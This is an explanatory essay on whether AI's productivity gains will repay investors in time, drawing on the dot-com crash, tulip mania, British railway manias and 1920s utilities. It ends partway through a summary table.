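# Will AI's productivity gains come in time for today's investors? The dot-com comparison and its limits

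## What would count as AI paying off in time?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies and investors have put more than a trillion dollars into artificial intelligence (AI). The money has gone into chips, the data centres that house them, and laboratories that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the people who supplied it expect AI to make the economy much more productive, and expect to receive part of the extra output as profit. Economists and investors disagree about how large the gains will be, how soon they will come and who will keep them.

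The usual comparison is with the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, when investors drove shares in internet companies to very high prices. Many then lost most of their money, although the internet did go on to change the economy. A person could be right about the technology and still lose money on the shares. Investors now have the same doubt about AI. When AI shares fell on 4 December 2026, The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) gave the underlying cause as worry that AI might not produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centres. Productivity can rise across an economy even if investors see little profit.

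### Productivity, value and bubbles

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery goes from making 20 loaves per hour of work to making 22, its labour productivity has risen by 10%. The owner might have bought another oven, which is an example of what economists call capital deepening, an increase in equipment and software per worker. Or the owner might have planned the baking better so that no oven sat idle, and got more bread from the same hours and ovens. Of these two changes, only better planning raises total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all inputs together, including labour and capital.

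There is a standard formula for separating the two:

growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked)

In rich economies, capital's share is roughly a third. So if the bakery's equipment per hour worked grew by 15%, the new equipment would account for about 5 percentage points of the 10% rise, and TFP for the other 5.

The split matters because ovens cost money. A country that builds many data centres may well show higher output per hour, but part of that rise comes from capital that somebody had to pay for. TFP growth is closer to a free gain. Neither measure shows who gets the money, though. If rival bakeries make the same improvements, competition may force them to pass the whole gain on to customers as cheaper bread.

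Investors care about fundamental value, the present value of the cash an asset will pay its owners. If a company will pay 100 dollars per share in a year and then close, a share's fundamental value today is somewhat under 100 dollars, because buyers want compensation for waiting. A bubble is a period in which prices stay well above fundamental value because buyers hope to resell. If people pay 150 dollars for that same share because they expect to resell it for 180 next month, they are in a bubble.

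Economists also use the word "bubble" for a building boom. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes a financial bubble, in which investors buy because they expect prices to rise and their buying pushes prices up, from a bubble in the real economy, in which firms race to build a network and end up with far more capacity than anyone yet needs. The two usually occur together, as they did with the internet.

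The bubble in the 100-dollar share is easy to spot because the payment is known, but nobody knows what AI companies will pay their owners in 2035. For similar reasons, Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubts that talk of bubbles means much. People who use the word rarely offer a test that would identify a bubble before it ends. But the question of investors' returns doesn't depend on that argument. Investors can lose heavily without a bubble if an honest forecast proves too hopeful, and they can profit greatly from a bubble if they sell quickly.

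### Who is waiting, and how long they can wait

How soon AI must pay off depends on the investor's holding period, which is how long they can and will keep an investment. "Lifetime" here means that period, not the investor's lifespan.

Shareholders of chip and cloud companies are the most visible group. Nvidia, Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices design chips, while the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power over the internet. A chip company is paid when a customer equips a data centre, possibly years before any gain in productivity, so AI can appear to have already repaid the chip company's shareholders. Its future profits still depend on sales of AI software. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* that revenue from this software funds data-centre budgets, which lead to orders for processors and memory. Weak sales at one big AI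 laboratory can therefore hurt the whole group.

These shareholders can sell on any trading day, and they seem to hold their shares only briefly. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Buy & Hold is Dead, Long Live Buy & Hold* (2023) gives an average holding period of 10 months for US shares, down from five years in the 1970s, and two and a half years for mutual funds. The figure for shares comes from the broker eToro, whose *The costs of rising short-termism* calculates it by dividing the value of the stock market by the value of the shares traded in a year. A few frequent traders can greatly lower this average. If 90% of shares never changed hands and the other 10% did so once a month, yearly trading would be 1.2 times the value of the market, and the average holding period would be exactly 10 months. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long a typical owner could hold on.

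The backers of AI laboratories are more patient, partly because they have to be. Many invest through private funds, which typically lock money up for five to ten years, according to the *FCLTCompass 2025 Report* (2025), a yearly survey of investors' time horizons by FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investing. Others are large companies with no set date for selling. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

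A stock-market listing lets such backers sell their shares, though not all at once. Early holders usually agree not to sell for 180 days afterwards, and The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that Anthropic was considering a longer wait. Employees were given an exception and could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading in November 2026. Backers that look patient may also have shareholders of their own who can sell at any time, as does the Japanese group SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI. On 4 December SoftBank's share price swung from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within a day, after a report that OpenAI's revenue was behind target.

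Lenders to data centres care less about how large AI's gains eventually are than about whether enough revenue arrives in time to repay them. If a loan is due in seven years, large AI profits in year twelve don't help the lender if the borrower has already failed. Lenders also don't share in unusually large profits, because the most they can receive is the sum lent plus interest. In exchange, they have a claim ahead of shareholders if the company fails.

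The last group is the largest in number, and many of its members may not think of themselves as AI investors. An index fund buys every share in a stock-market index, usually in proportion to each company's market value, so anyone with a pension or savings plan in such a fund has a larger share of their money in AI companies as those companies' prices rise. FCLTGlobal estimates that in 2024 households had an investment horizon of about nine years, and institutions such as pension funds and insurers had one of a little over five and a half. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, can invest for decades. These are intended horizons, which FCLTGlobal works out largely from investors' governing documents and the kinds of assets they hold. That is why they are so much longer than eToro's 10 months.

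Job loss, illness or retirement can force households to sell sooner than they intended. FCLTGlobal finds that households often buy high and sell low outside retirement accounts. If a 30-year-old and a 64-year-old own the same index fund, only the younger can comfortably wait through fifteen years of poor returns.

Any of these investors can sell before the productivity gains arrive. A venture fund can sell its stake in a laboratory if it finds a buyer who believes that AI will raise productivity. But investors as a group cannot be repaid this way, because one investor's sale is another's purchase. The money that finally repays them has to come from the companies' own cash.

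### Three conditions

AI investors will come out ahead only if the productivity gains arrive, AI companies keep enough of those gains as profit, and the investors paid a low enough price. People discussing an AI bubble often treat evidence for the first condition, such as a model that writes good software, as evidence for all three.

The first condition can fail even when the technology works. EconoFact describes a "dashed expectations" ending, in which a new technology brings large returns in some sectors but does little for overall productivity in the short to medium term, often because people need longer than expected to develop the skills and products that use it. Something better may also come along, as railways did for the canals of the early nineteenth century. Even then, some companies may earn well for a while because customers will pay for tools they hope will help, but customers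 seem unlikely to keep paying indefinitely if the tools don't.

Even if AI raises productivity, the companies that built the models could struggle. If many firms sell much the same AI, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it, and the benefit goes to the businesses and people who use it. The makers' capture share is the part of a technology's benefit that they keep as profit. According to EconoFact in December 2025, chip makers were earning enormous profits while income from AI software remained quite limited. The claim about software soon became outdated. Anthropic's revenue reached 16.3 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, about 1,300% more than a year earlier, according to Dina. That figure doesn't subtract costs, including the high cost of computing.

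The industry may also capture gains from AI that a particular company does not. EconoFact cites Netscape and MySpace, early internet leaders that declined while others prospered. A saver with an index fund owns both winners and losers, but someone who has put everything into one AI laboratory needs it to be among the winners.

The price an investor pays is the easiest condition to forget because it has nothing to do with AI. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to investors at 83 dollars each, according to its announcement when the sale closed (Anthropic, 2026). On the first day of trading, the shares opened at 111.50 dollars and stood at around 95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By then, a buyer at the offer price was up 14% and a buyer at the opening price was down 15%. Over ten years, this gap matters less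 than what Anthropic earns, but the second buyer will still have paid a third more for the same shares.

### What waiting costs

Time enters through discounting, the method for working out what a future payment is worth today. It starts from the required return, the yearly return an investor demands for waiting and for bearing risk. The US government was paying about 5% a year on ten-year loans on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and an investor in something as uncertain as AI will want a good deal more than that. Say 10%. Then:

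value today = future payment ÷ (1 + required return)^years

At 10%, 100 dollars due in 5 years is worth 62 dollars today, and 100 dollars due in 15 years is worth 24. Put the other way round, a payoff that comes ten years later has to be 2.6 times as large to be worth the same now. The required return itself makes a difference too, and it makes more difference the longer the wait:

| 100 dollars due in | Worth today at 8% | at 10% | at 12% |
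|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 68 | 62 | 57 |
| 10 years | 46 | 39 | 32 |
| 15 years | 32 | 24 | 18 |

Raising the discount rate from 8% to 12% cuts the value of the nearest payment by about a sixth and that of the most distant one by more than two fifths. Shares in companies whose profits are far in the future can therefore fall sharply when interest rates rise, even without bad news about AI.

The same sum puts numbers on the three conditions. Imagine that AI will produce a benefit worth 1,000 dollars in five years' time, that its makers will keep a tenth of it, and that an investor can buy the right to that 100 dollars for 50 today. At a required return of 10% the right is worth 62, so this is a good purchase. Now let one thing go wrong at a time:

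- The benefit comes in year 15 instead of year 5. The investor doubles her money, but that works out at 4.7% a year, less than the government bond paid with far less risk.
- The makers keep a twentieth instead of a tenth. She gets her 50 dollars back after five years and has earned nothing.
- She pays 80 dollars instead of 50. Everything arrives exactly as forecast, and she makes 4.6% a year.

In each of these cases, she gets back at least as many dollars as she put in. Investors usually lose money outright because they have to sell. Suppose another investor pays the full 62 dollars and needs the money back after three years. If the payment is still expected in year 5, he can sell the right to it for 83 dollars, earning his 10% a year even though AI has not yet paid anything out. But if everyone now expects the payment in year 15, the right is worth only 32 dollars, and he loses about half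 his money even though the technology will still deliver everything its makers promised. An investor who could hold on for the full 15 years would earn a poor return of about 3% a year but would avoid that loss.

Investment in AI was at a record in December 2026, with Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue at 107.6 billion dollars, more than double that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). But AI shares were well below their October highs. On 4 December, the PHLX Semiconductor Index of 30 chip companies closed about 29% below its 6 October level, as given in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026), and even further below its June record.

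## What happened to dot-com investors?

Internet shares fell much further after March 2000 than AI shares had by early December 2026, and many dot-com investors never got their money back. The usual measure is the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where most young technology companies listed.

### Boom and crash

The Nasdaq first closed above 1,000 on 17 July 1995, according to Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite*. Three weeks later Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold shares to the public, and the internet boom was under way. The index took more than four years to rise from 1,000 to 3,000, which it passed in November 1999, and four more months to pass 5,000. In 1999 it rose 86%, according to Goldman Sachs, which links the rise to the abundant money that followed the US central bank's interest-rate cuts of 1998.

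The Nasdaq peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. By then the central bank was raising its rate again, from about 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, as Smith (2025) recounts in *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*. Safe bonds now paid more, and many internet companies were running out of cash. The index fell, with several rallies, until it closed at 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002, a loss of 78%. It had to rise to four and a half times that low to regain its peak, which it did on 23 April 2015, as reported in Reuters' *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015).

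Even then, someone who had bought in March 2000 had not fully recovered after inflation. The old peak was equal to 6,908 points in 2015 dollars, according to Fox Business' *By the numbers*, so the index was still about 27% below it in real terms, though dividends made up part of the gap. The makeup of the index had also changed. Technology companies fell from 65% of it in 2000 to 42% in 2015, and their number dropped from 1,207 to 443. The Miami Herald pointed out that Apple was struggling in 2000 and Facebook did not exist. People who had bought only technology shares did worse than the Nasdaq as a whole. The technology sector of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was still about 21% below its March 2000 level, Reuters reported.

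Diversified investors lost less. While the Nasdaq lost 78%, the S&P 500 lost 44% and the Dow Jones index of 30 big companies lost 27%, according to AP (2013). The S&P 500 returned to its old peak in 2007. The date of purchase mattered just as much. Someone who bought the Nasdaq at 1,000 in July 1995 and held it through the boom and crash was 11% ahead at the index's 2002 low.

### Four investments

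Pets.com sold pet food and toys online. It listed in February 2000 at $11 a share and announced that November that it was closing, when its shares were at 19 cents. By Smith's figure, it had used up about $300 million. Its shareholders could not recover their money by waiting, because they no longer owned anything. Chewy, which started in 2011, later showed that the idea could work by building a large business selling pet supplies online.

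Amazon came close to the same end. Its shares reached $106.68 in December 1999 and had fallen 94%, to about $6, by the autumn of 2001. (These are prices as quoted in 2009, before Amazon split each share into 20.) Yet the business grew throughout. When the shares were already down more than 80%, Bezos (2001) reported in *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* that sales had risen from $1.64 billion to $2.76 billion in a year and that Amazon had 20 million customers, up from 14 million. He was right that the company was stronger than ever, but anyone who bought shares because of the letter soon lost money. The shares fell another 42% from March to September 2001, according to Kiplinger's *How Amazon Stock Became a Member of the 100,000% Return Club*.

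Amazon lost 1.4 billion dollars in 2000 and made its first yearly profit in 2003, according to figures from the investor Tunguz. Its shares did not pass their 1999 high until 23 October 2009, when they closed at 118.49 dollars, according to CNNMoney's *Amazon shares close at record high* (2009). Someone who bought at the 1999 high had by then earned about 1% a year. To earn the 10% a year that an investor might have demanded for the risk, the buyer would have needed the price to reach about 270 dollars. People who bought when Amazon first listed in 1997 paid the equivalent of 1.50 dollars a share. Even when the price bottomed out at 5.51 dollars, they had more than three times their money, based on prices in Elfenbein's *Amazon Makes New All-Time High* (2010).

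Cisco is the most instructive of the four because it was a solid, profitable company that made the switches and routers that direct internet traffic. Its revenue grew by nearly 60% a year from 1995 to 2000, and its shares rose by roughly 4,000% between the end of 1994 and March 2000, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*. At $80.06 a share, it was briefly the most valuable company in the world, worth more than $550 billion. Analysts expected sales to grow by over 35% in each of the next two years. Instead, customers stopped building networks, sales shrank in the 2002 and 2003 financial years, and the shares fell by nearly 90%.

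Cisco's share price did not regain its 2000 peak until December 2025. By then, its revenue had nearly quintupled and its earnings per share had grown eightfold, according to Slashdot's *Cisco Stock Hits New All-Time High*, so investors were paying an eighth as much for each dollar of earnings. Buyers in 2000 had paid in advance for about 25 years of growth. Cisco's market value was still about $250 billion below its peak because the company had bought back many of its shares. Investors who bought at the peak received dividends from 2011 onwards but lost heavily to inflation. The AI boom then pushed the shares higher, and they reached $119.36 in May 2026, as Estrada (2026) reported in *Critical infrastructure for the AI era*.

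Global Crossing, founded in 1997, laid fibre-optic cables under oceans and across continents. Its shares peaked at more than $60. In January 2002 it filed for bankruptcy with about $12 billion of debt, and the shareholders lost everything. Its chairman, Gary Winnick, had sold about $750 million of shares before the crash.

### Debt and dark fibre

Global Crossing's customers did eventually come, as internet traffic kept growing through the crash. But the builders had borrowed on the assumption that traffic would grow much faster. WorldCom, a large telephone company, claimed that it was doubling every 100 days. According to Smith, it was doubling about once a year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year. A builder who believed WorldCom would therefore plan for six times as much traffic as arrived in the first year, and the error would multiply every year after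 that.

Several companies built for the same imagined customers. They laid more than 80 million miles of fibre in the US, and four years after the crash 85% to 95% of the fibre from the 1990s was still unused, or "dark", by Smith's account. That share overstates the waste, because most of the cost of a cable on land is in digging the trench, so builders put in many spare strands at once and expect to use them later. But engineers were also learning to send many colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of the fibre already in use, and prices for carrying data collapsed.

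To see why this ruined the builders, suppose a company borrows 1 billion dollars at 10% to build a network. It owes 100 million dollars a year in interest and expects 200 million in revenue, with running costs of 30 million. Then traffic doubles, as hoped, but the price of carrying it falls by 80%, so revenue is only 80 million. The network still earns 50 million more than it costs to run, so it is worth keeping in operation, but that covers only half the interest, and the company goes bankrupt. If a new owner buys the network from the lenders for 100 million dollars, the same 50 million is a return of 50% a year.

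Something similar happened across the industry. Telecom companies had invested over 500 billion dollars, mostly borrowed, in the five years after a 1996 law opened up the US market. When the borrowers failed, their bondholders recovered a little over 20% of what they had lent. Among suppliers, Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from nearly 100 dollars a share to about 1 dollar, and yearly revenue at the equipment maker Ciena dropped from 1.6 billion dollars to 300 million, Smith writes. The Singapore company ST Telemedia bought 61.5% of the reorganised Global Crossing for 250 million dollars. The networks kept running under their new owners, who had little debt and could sell capacity cheaply. YouTube, which started in 2005, and Netflix, which began streaming films in 2007, could send video at prices that the earlier investors' losses had helped bring down.

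### How many dot-coms survived

In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) tested the popular memory that nearly all internet companies went bust. They used the files of a venture capital fund in the north-eastern US, which aren't limited to famous successes and failures because they include everyone who asked the fund for money, even the many it turned down. The economists removed companies that weren't internet businesses or that never offered anything for sale on a website, which left 788 firms to follow.

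In 2004, 48% of the dot-com firms were still operating, including 57 that another company had bought. Without those, the figure would be about 40%. The dot-coms did not close unusually fast for firms in a new industry. About 14% closed in a typical year after 1999, close to the 15% rate for both carmakers in the 1900s and television makers in the early 1950s. In 1921, their worst year, 30% of American tyre makers disappeared.

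Their investors did badly anyway. A firm can survive for years as a modest business without ever giving its investors an adequate return. Goldfarb and colleagues looked separately at the 138 firms that had each raised at least $3 million, for a total of $2.92 billion. Half had closed. Another 17 had been sold or listed on the stock market, giving investors a chance to cash in, for an average of $72.6 million each, or about $1.2 billion in total. The return on these two groups together was −44.5% a year. The remaining 52 firms were still private and hard to value, but even if all of them later did as well as the 17, the return on the whole set would be only 11.1% a year.

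The study blames a strategy known as "get big fast". Many venture capitalists believed that the first company to grow large in each online market would keep that market, so they gave start-ups huge sums to spend on growth. They saw one another making such bets and set aside their own doubts. Webvan, an online grocer, rushed to be first and went bankrupt in 2001. According to *Lessons of the Last Bubble* in strategy+business, FreshDirect entered the same trade slowly from one site in Queens, New York, and was still expanding there after the crash. Among the 788 firms in the sample, those that had raised more money were not measurably more likely to survive. The economists acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because investors choose which firms to fund and may close a disappointing one sooner than its founder would.

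Early venture investors did much better. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Hendershott, who found that a dollar of venture money put into dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, after most of the crash. Almost all of that gain came from a few companies funded between 1995 and 1997.

### How prices got so high

In *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, Ofek and Richardson estimated how much growth buyers were paying for in early 2000, using 400 internet companies. The standard measure is the price-earnings ratio, a company's market value divided by its yearly profit, and a ratio of 20 is on the high side by historical standards. The internet companies as a group had no profit, so the two economists assumed that each earned as much on its sales as an ordinary company in the same line of business. The 50 online retailers, for example, had sales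 of 4.5 billion dollars and were losing 3.6 billion. At the 1.9% margin of ordinary retailers, they would have made 85 million. The stock market valued them at 72.7 billion, or 856 times that hypothetical profit.

For all the internet companies together the ratio was 605. If it is to come down to 20 while shareholders earn their required return, and the companies reinvest all their profits, then:

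605 × ((1 + required return) ÷ (1 + profit growth))^years = 20

At a required return of 16%, internet companies' profits would have had to grow by 63% a year for ten years, to about 133 times their starting level. Ofek and Richardson compare this with US companies from 1951 to 1998, the best 2% of which managed about 31% a year over ten years, or fifteenfold growth in total. The internet sector as a whole would have had to grow much faster than that, starting from a level of profit it had not yet reached.

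Some economists have answered that uncertainty can justify a high price. Suppose a company's profits are equally likely to grow at 10% or 50% a year for ten years. At the average rate of 30%, they would grow 14-fold, but the average of the two possible outcomes is 30-fold, because the good outcome is so much larger. A small chance of owning the next giant can therefore be worth a lot. This is a fair defence of paying a high price for one young company, and Amazon's later history supports it. It is a weaker defence of prices across the whole sector, because the 133-fold growth was the average needed across all 400 companies, including the winners.

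Sceptics can push a share's price down by selling it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. But in *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson found signs that short sellers had nearly run out of internet shares to borrow. Short sellers leave the sale money with the lender as a deposit, and the lender pays less interest on it when the share is scarce. In February 2000 lenders paid an average of 4.3% on internet shares and 5.4% on others. Short selling was also risky, since a short seller loses as much as the original sale brought in if the share doubles. Some professional investors preferred to hold internet shares while prices rose. That left optimists to set the price. Many of them were private individuals. Institutions such as pension funds held 26% of the typical internet company, compared with 40% of other companies.

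Founders and early backers, who knew these companies best, mostly couldn't sell at first because of lock-ups, the usual agreements not to sell soon after a listing. Ofek and Richardson followed 305 companies and found that prices typically began to slip, relative to other internet shares, shortly before the lock-up ended. Among companies whose lock-ups ended before the crash, the loss over the following months was around a third. Insiders kept selling steadily for at least half a year. So many companies had listed in 1999 that their lock-ups ended close together, and by the summer of 2000 almost $300 billion of shares had become free to sell. From the start of March to the end of April 2000, an index of internet shares fell from 1,030 to 430.

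The evidence that the end of lock-ups brought down individual companies' share prices is strong, because lock-ups ended on different dates and the pattern kept repeating. It is less certain that they also brought down the whole market, because the market crashed only once and interest rates were rising at the same time.

### Productivity rose anyway

US labour productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, compared with about 1.5% a year over the previous two decades. After nine years, output per hour was about 12% higher than it would have been at the old rate. The speed-up began at about the same time as the boom, and economists argued for years over whether it would last. Some of the fastest growth came in 2002 and 2003, when share prices were near their lowest. An investor who correctly predicted this growth in March 2000 and bought the Nasdaq because of it would have lost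 78% of her money within three years.

Dot-com investors lost money even though productivity gains were already arriving when they bought. Most of them lost because they had paid too much, as Cisco's buyers did, or because they owned companies that went bankrupt before benefiting from the gains.

A good objection to this is that much of the productivity growth may have had little to do with the internet, in which case the internet's own gains could still have come late. Online companies were too small to have done much directly. The 50 online retailers in Ofek and Richardson's sample had sales of $4.5 billion in an economy that produced about $10 trillion a year. If they had doubled their output without hiring anyone, national output would have risen by less than 0.05%.

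Economists usually attribute more of the productivity speed-up to computers and the chips inside them than to the internet. Chip makers improved their products very quickly in the late 1990s, which raised TFP in their own industry. Computer prices then fell so fast that other businesses bought many more of them, which is capital deepening. Shops and wholesalers also made large gains. Chains such as Walmart used barcodes and computerised stock control to move more goods with fewer hours of work, and they took business from less efficient rivals. Much of that began before the web and ran on private networks. The internet did help by giving firms a reason to buy computers and a cheap way to place orders and share information, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from the rest. It probably accounted for a minority of the speed-up before 2000 and a somewhat larger share afterwards.

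Companies like Pets.com and Webvan failed partly because they ran out of money before enough people were used to shopping online. But bad timing probably wasn't the main reason investors lost money, because shares also fell in companies whose products were already raising productivity. Chip making had some of the fastest productivity growth in the economy, yet chip makers' shares fell about as far as the Nasdaq between 2000 and 2002.

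## What do tulips, railways and electricity teach?

The dot-com boom is only one case, and investors in another boom might have done better. Commentators on AI also mention the Dutch tulip trade of the 1630s and the British railways of the 1840s. They mention American electricity companies of the 1920s less often, although economists frequently compare AI to electricity.

### Tulips

Most people know Tulip Mania from Charles Mackay, a Victorian journalist whose book on popular delusions is still in print. In his version, Dutch people of every class bought tulip bulbs through the winter of 1636–37, hoping to sell them for more. He wrote that after prices collapsed in February 1637, bulbs would not fetch a tenth of their peak price and the country suffered for years. The business professors Benartzi and Puntoni still cite the episode as their example of prices with no real value behind them.

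*Famous First Bubbles* (Garber, 1990) traces Mackay's story back to three anonymous pamphlets from 1637, whose writers wanted to discourage speculation. Garber thinks most of the high prices made sense. The prized tulips carried a virus that gave their petals feathered patterns. Seeds did not pass on a pattern, so to reproduce a flower, growers had to wait for its bulb to produce buds. An admired variety was therefore very scarce at first, and the owner of the first bulb could sell its offspring for years. The price of each bulb fell as the bulbs multiplied. Prices of new flower varieties still start high and fall in this way.

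Garber then checked whether prices fell unusually fast after the peak. He found later prices for three rare bulbs, including an English Admiral that fell from 700 guilders in February 1637 to 210 about five years later. On average the three lost 32% a year, continuously compounded, compared with 28.5% for prized bulbs in the eighteenth century, when there was no mania. Over five years that difference adds up to about 16%, so by this reckoning the crash itself lowered prices by no more than 16%. (Growers could break even at the normal rate of decline if their stock of bulbs increased by a third each year.) But three bulbs are a small sample, and a normal rate of decline doesn't prove that the starting price was reasonable.

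The prices of common bulbs are harder to justify. From November 1636 people with little money traded these bulbs in taverns, using contracts for later delivery because the bulbs were in the ground. The price of one variety, the Switser, rose nearly fivefold, from 0.035 guilders per aas (a twentieth of a gram) on 23 January to 0.17 on 5 February. Within days it fell to 0.11. It is hard to think of any news about tulips that could have justified the rise, and the obvious explanation is that buyers hoped to resell. Garber accepts in *Tulipmania* (1989) that this last month may have been a bubble.

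The economist Earl Thompson proposed an explanation even for that month's extreme prices. After the crash, the city of Haarlem let buyers cancel their contracts for 3.5% of the agreed price, which in effect turned the contracts into options. Thompson argued that traders had expected something like this since about the end of November. If so, a buyer who signed for a bulb at 1,000 guilders was risking only 35 guilders and could agree to almost any price. But this explanation requires tavern traders to have guessed months ahead what the authorities would do, and the evidence that they did is indirect.

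Tulip mania seems to have ruined few people. The historian Anne Goldgar searched Dutch archives and found only 37 people who had paid more than 300 guilders, roughly a craftsman's yearly wage, for a bulb. She found no one whom tulips had bankrupted. The mania is also unlikely to have wrecked the Dutch economy. Cochrane points out in a review of Garber's work that the Dutch East India Company's share price rose from 229 in March 1636 to 412 by 1639.

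Tulip mania shows how far the hope of resale can move a price in a fortnight, and the same can happen to AI shares. But AI investors can't learn anything from it about waiting for productivity gains, because nobody bought a tulip expecting it to make the Dutch economy more productive in ten years' time. Benartzi and Puntoni conclude that AI is no tulip mania because firms already find it useful, and cite a survey of about 800 executives in which roughly three quarters reported benefits. They are probably right, but that is little comfort to investors, because railways were useful too and many of their shareholders still lost money.

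### Railways

Britain had railway manias in the 1830s, the 1840s and the 1860s. The largest, in the 1840s, is the subject of *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Promoters would form a company, sell shares in it and ask Parliament for the power to make landowners sell their land. Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction came later, and spending on it peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or roughly 7% of national output. The entire national government spent about £50 million a year. Odlyzko estimates that construction over the whole mania cost as much, relative to the economy, as 4 to 5 trillion dollars would in the modern United States. Almost all of the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

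Railway investors could commit so much because they did not have to pay the full price at once. A buyer put down a deposit, often about a tenth of a share's price, and the company called for the rest as it built the line. Venture funds collect money from their backers in much the same way today.

Suppose a woman pays a £5 deposit on a £50 share. If investors then expect the fully paid share to be worth £55, she can sell her part-paid share for £10, doubling her money. If they expect it to be worth only £40, she has lost her deposit and would have to pay somebody £5 to take the share, because £45 is still owed on it. With £500 in savings, she could have signed up for 100 such shares and owed another £4,500. When companies called for further payments, many shareholders had to sell other shares to meet them, which pushed prices down further.

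Railway shares peaked in 1845, before most of the new lines existed, and reached their low at the end of 1849. An index of established railways fell by around 60%. In a letter that Odlyzko quotes, Charlotte Brontë wrote that her own shares had been issued at £50, had risen to £120 and were now at £20. They had paid a 10% dividend for some years, but she doubted that the next one would be paid. The 10% was on the original £50, so anyone who bought at £120 earned only about 4% a year even while the dividend lasted.

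In 1850, with shareholders in despair, railway companies still spent more on construction than in any year before 1845. They had already put so much money into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return was better than abandoning them and getting nothing.

Odlyzko blames bad forecasts of demand. Railway companies in the 1830s had employed "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already moving along a route, and their estimates had proved remarkably accurate. In the 1840s, he argues, reliable figures showed that there would not be enough traffic for all the planned lines, but investors ignored them. One reason was that sceptics had been wrong before. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, recounts that the mania of the 1830s was about half as large and at least as silly, with promoters proposing trains driven by sails and by rockets. Railway shares crashed in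 1837, but the lines then opened and did well, and investors who had held on made money, which is why Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it a successful mania. People who had learned from it to ignore the sceptics lost heavily ten years later.

The economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner dispute that railway investors were deluded. They find that railway shares were not obviously overpriced in 1845, given the dividends companies were paying. Prices later fell because dividends did. Some new lines competed with old ones for the same passengers, and many cost more to build than planned.

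This is a serious objection to the word "bubble", but it doesn't show that the investors judged well. They valued each railway on its current profits while together paying for thousands of miles of new track that would reduce those profits. A share can look reasonably priced today and still be a bad investment if the whole industry is expanding.

Railway shares recovered from their 1849 low, but dividends in the 1850s were mostly around 3% to 4%, far below the 10% people had hoped for. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country but commercially "great failures".

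The country did much better. Companies eventually built about two thirds of the lines Parliament had authorised, equal to more than half the length of Britain's network today. The financial historian William Quinn told Harford that the competing companies left an inefficient layout that still causes trouble, and that much of continental Europe avoided this through central planning. Odlyzko (2016) agrees about the waste but doubts that planners would have done better in the 1840s, because most experts shared the investors' mistaken ideas about who would use the railways. Quinn also notes that banks had mostly stayed out, so the crash did limited damage to everyone else.

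### Electric utilities

Investors in the 1920s saw American electricity companies as a rare combination of growth and safety. Each had a local monopoly, customers paid every month, and demand kept rising. After decades of slow progress, factories were also making large gains from electric motors, so a buyer in 1929 did not have to wait for those gains to arrive.

According to *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018), utility shares had at least doubled in the two years to July 1929. They rose another 11% by September and then crashed, and their return from July 1929 to July 1931 was −45%. The American stock market as a whole did slightly worse, so the loss over those two years had little to do with electricity.

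Debt made it much worse for some owners. Many utilities belonged to holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, and these often belonged to other holding companies. For example, a power company might have plant worth $100 million and debts of $60 million, so its shares are worth $40 million. A holding company buys all the shares by borrowing $24 million and raising $16 million from its own shareholders. A second holding company then buys the first for $16 million by borrowing $9.6 million and raising $6.4 million.

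If the plant gains 10% in value, the second holding company's shares go from $6.4 million to $16.4 million. If it loses 10%, the power company's shares are worth $30 million and the first holding company's are worth $6 million. The second holding company owns only those $6 million of shares and owes $9.6 million, so its shareholders have lost everything, even though the plant runs exactly as before.

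Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's secretary, built the best-known of these pyramids, which supplied electricity in more than 30 states. It collapsed in 1932. Insull's shareholders did not benefit from the growth in American households' electricity use, which continued through the worst years of the Depression.

Radio was the more exciting electrical investment. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*, shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929 and were down to $15 in 1932. Even counting dividends, they did not regain their 1929 level until the 1960s. By then RCA made most of its money from television.

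| Episode | Lasting asset | Debt | Productivity gain | Result for peak buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulips, 1637 | New flower varieties | Unpaid contracts | None | Switser bulbs down 35% in days; many buyers could cancel for a small fee |
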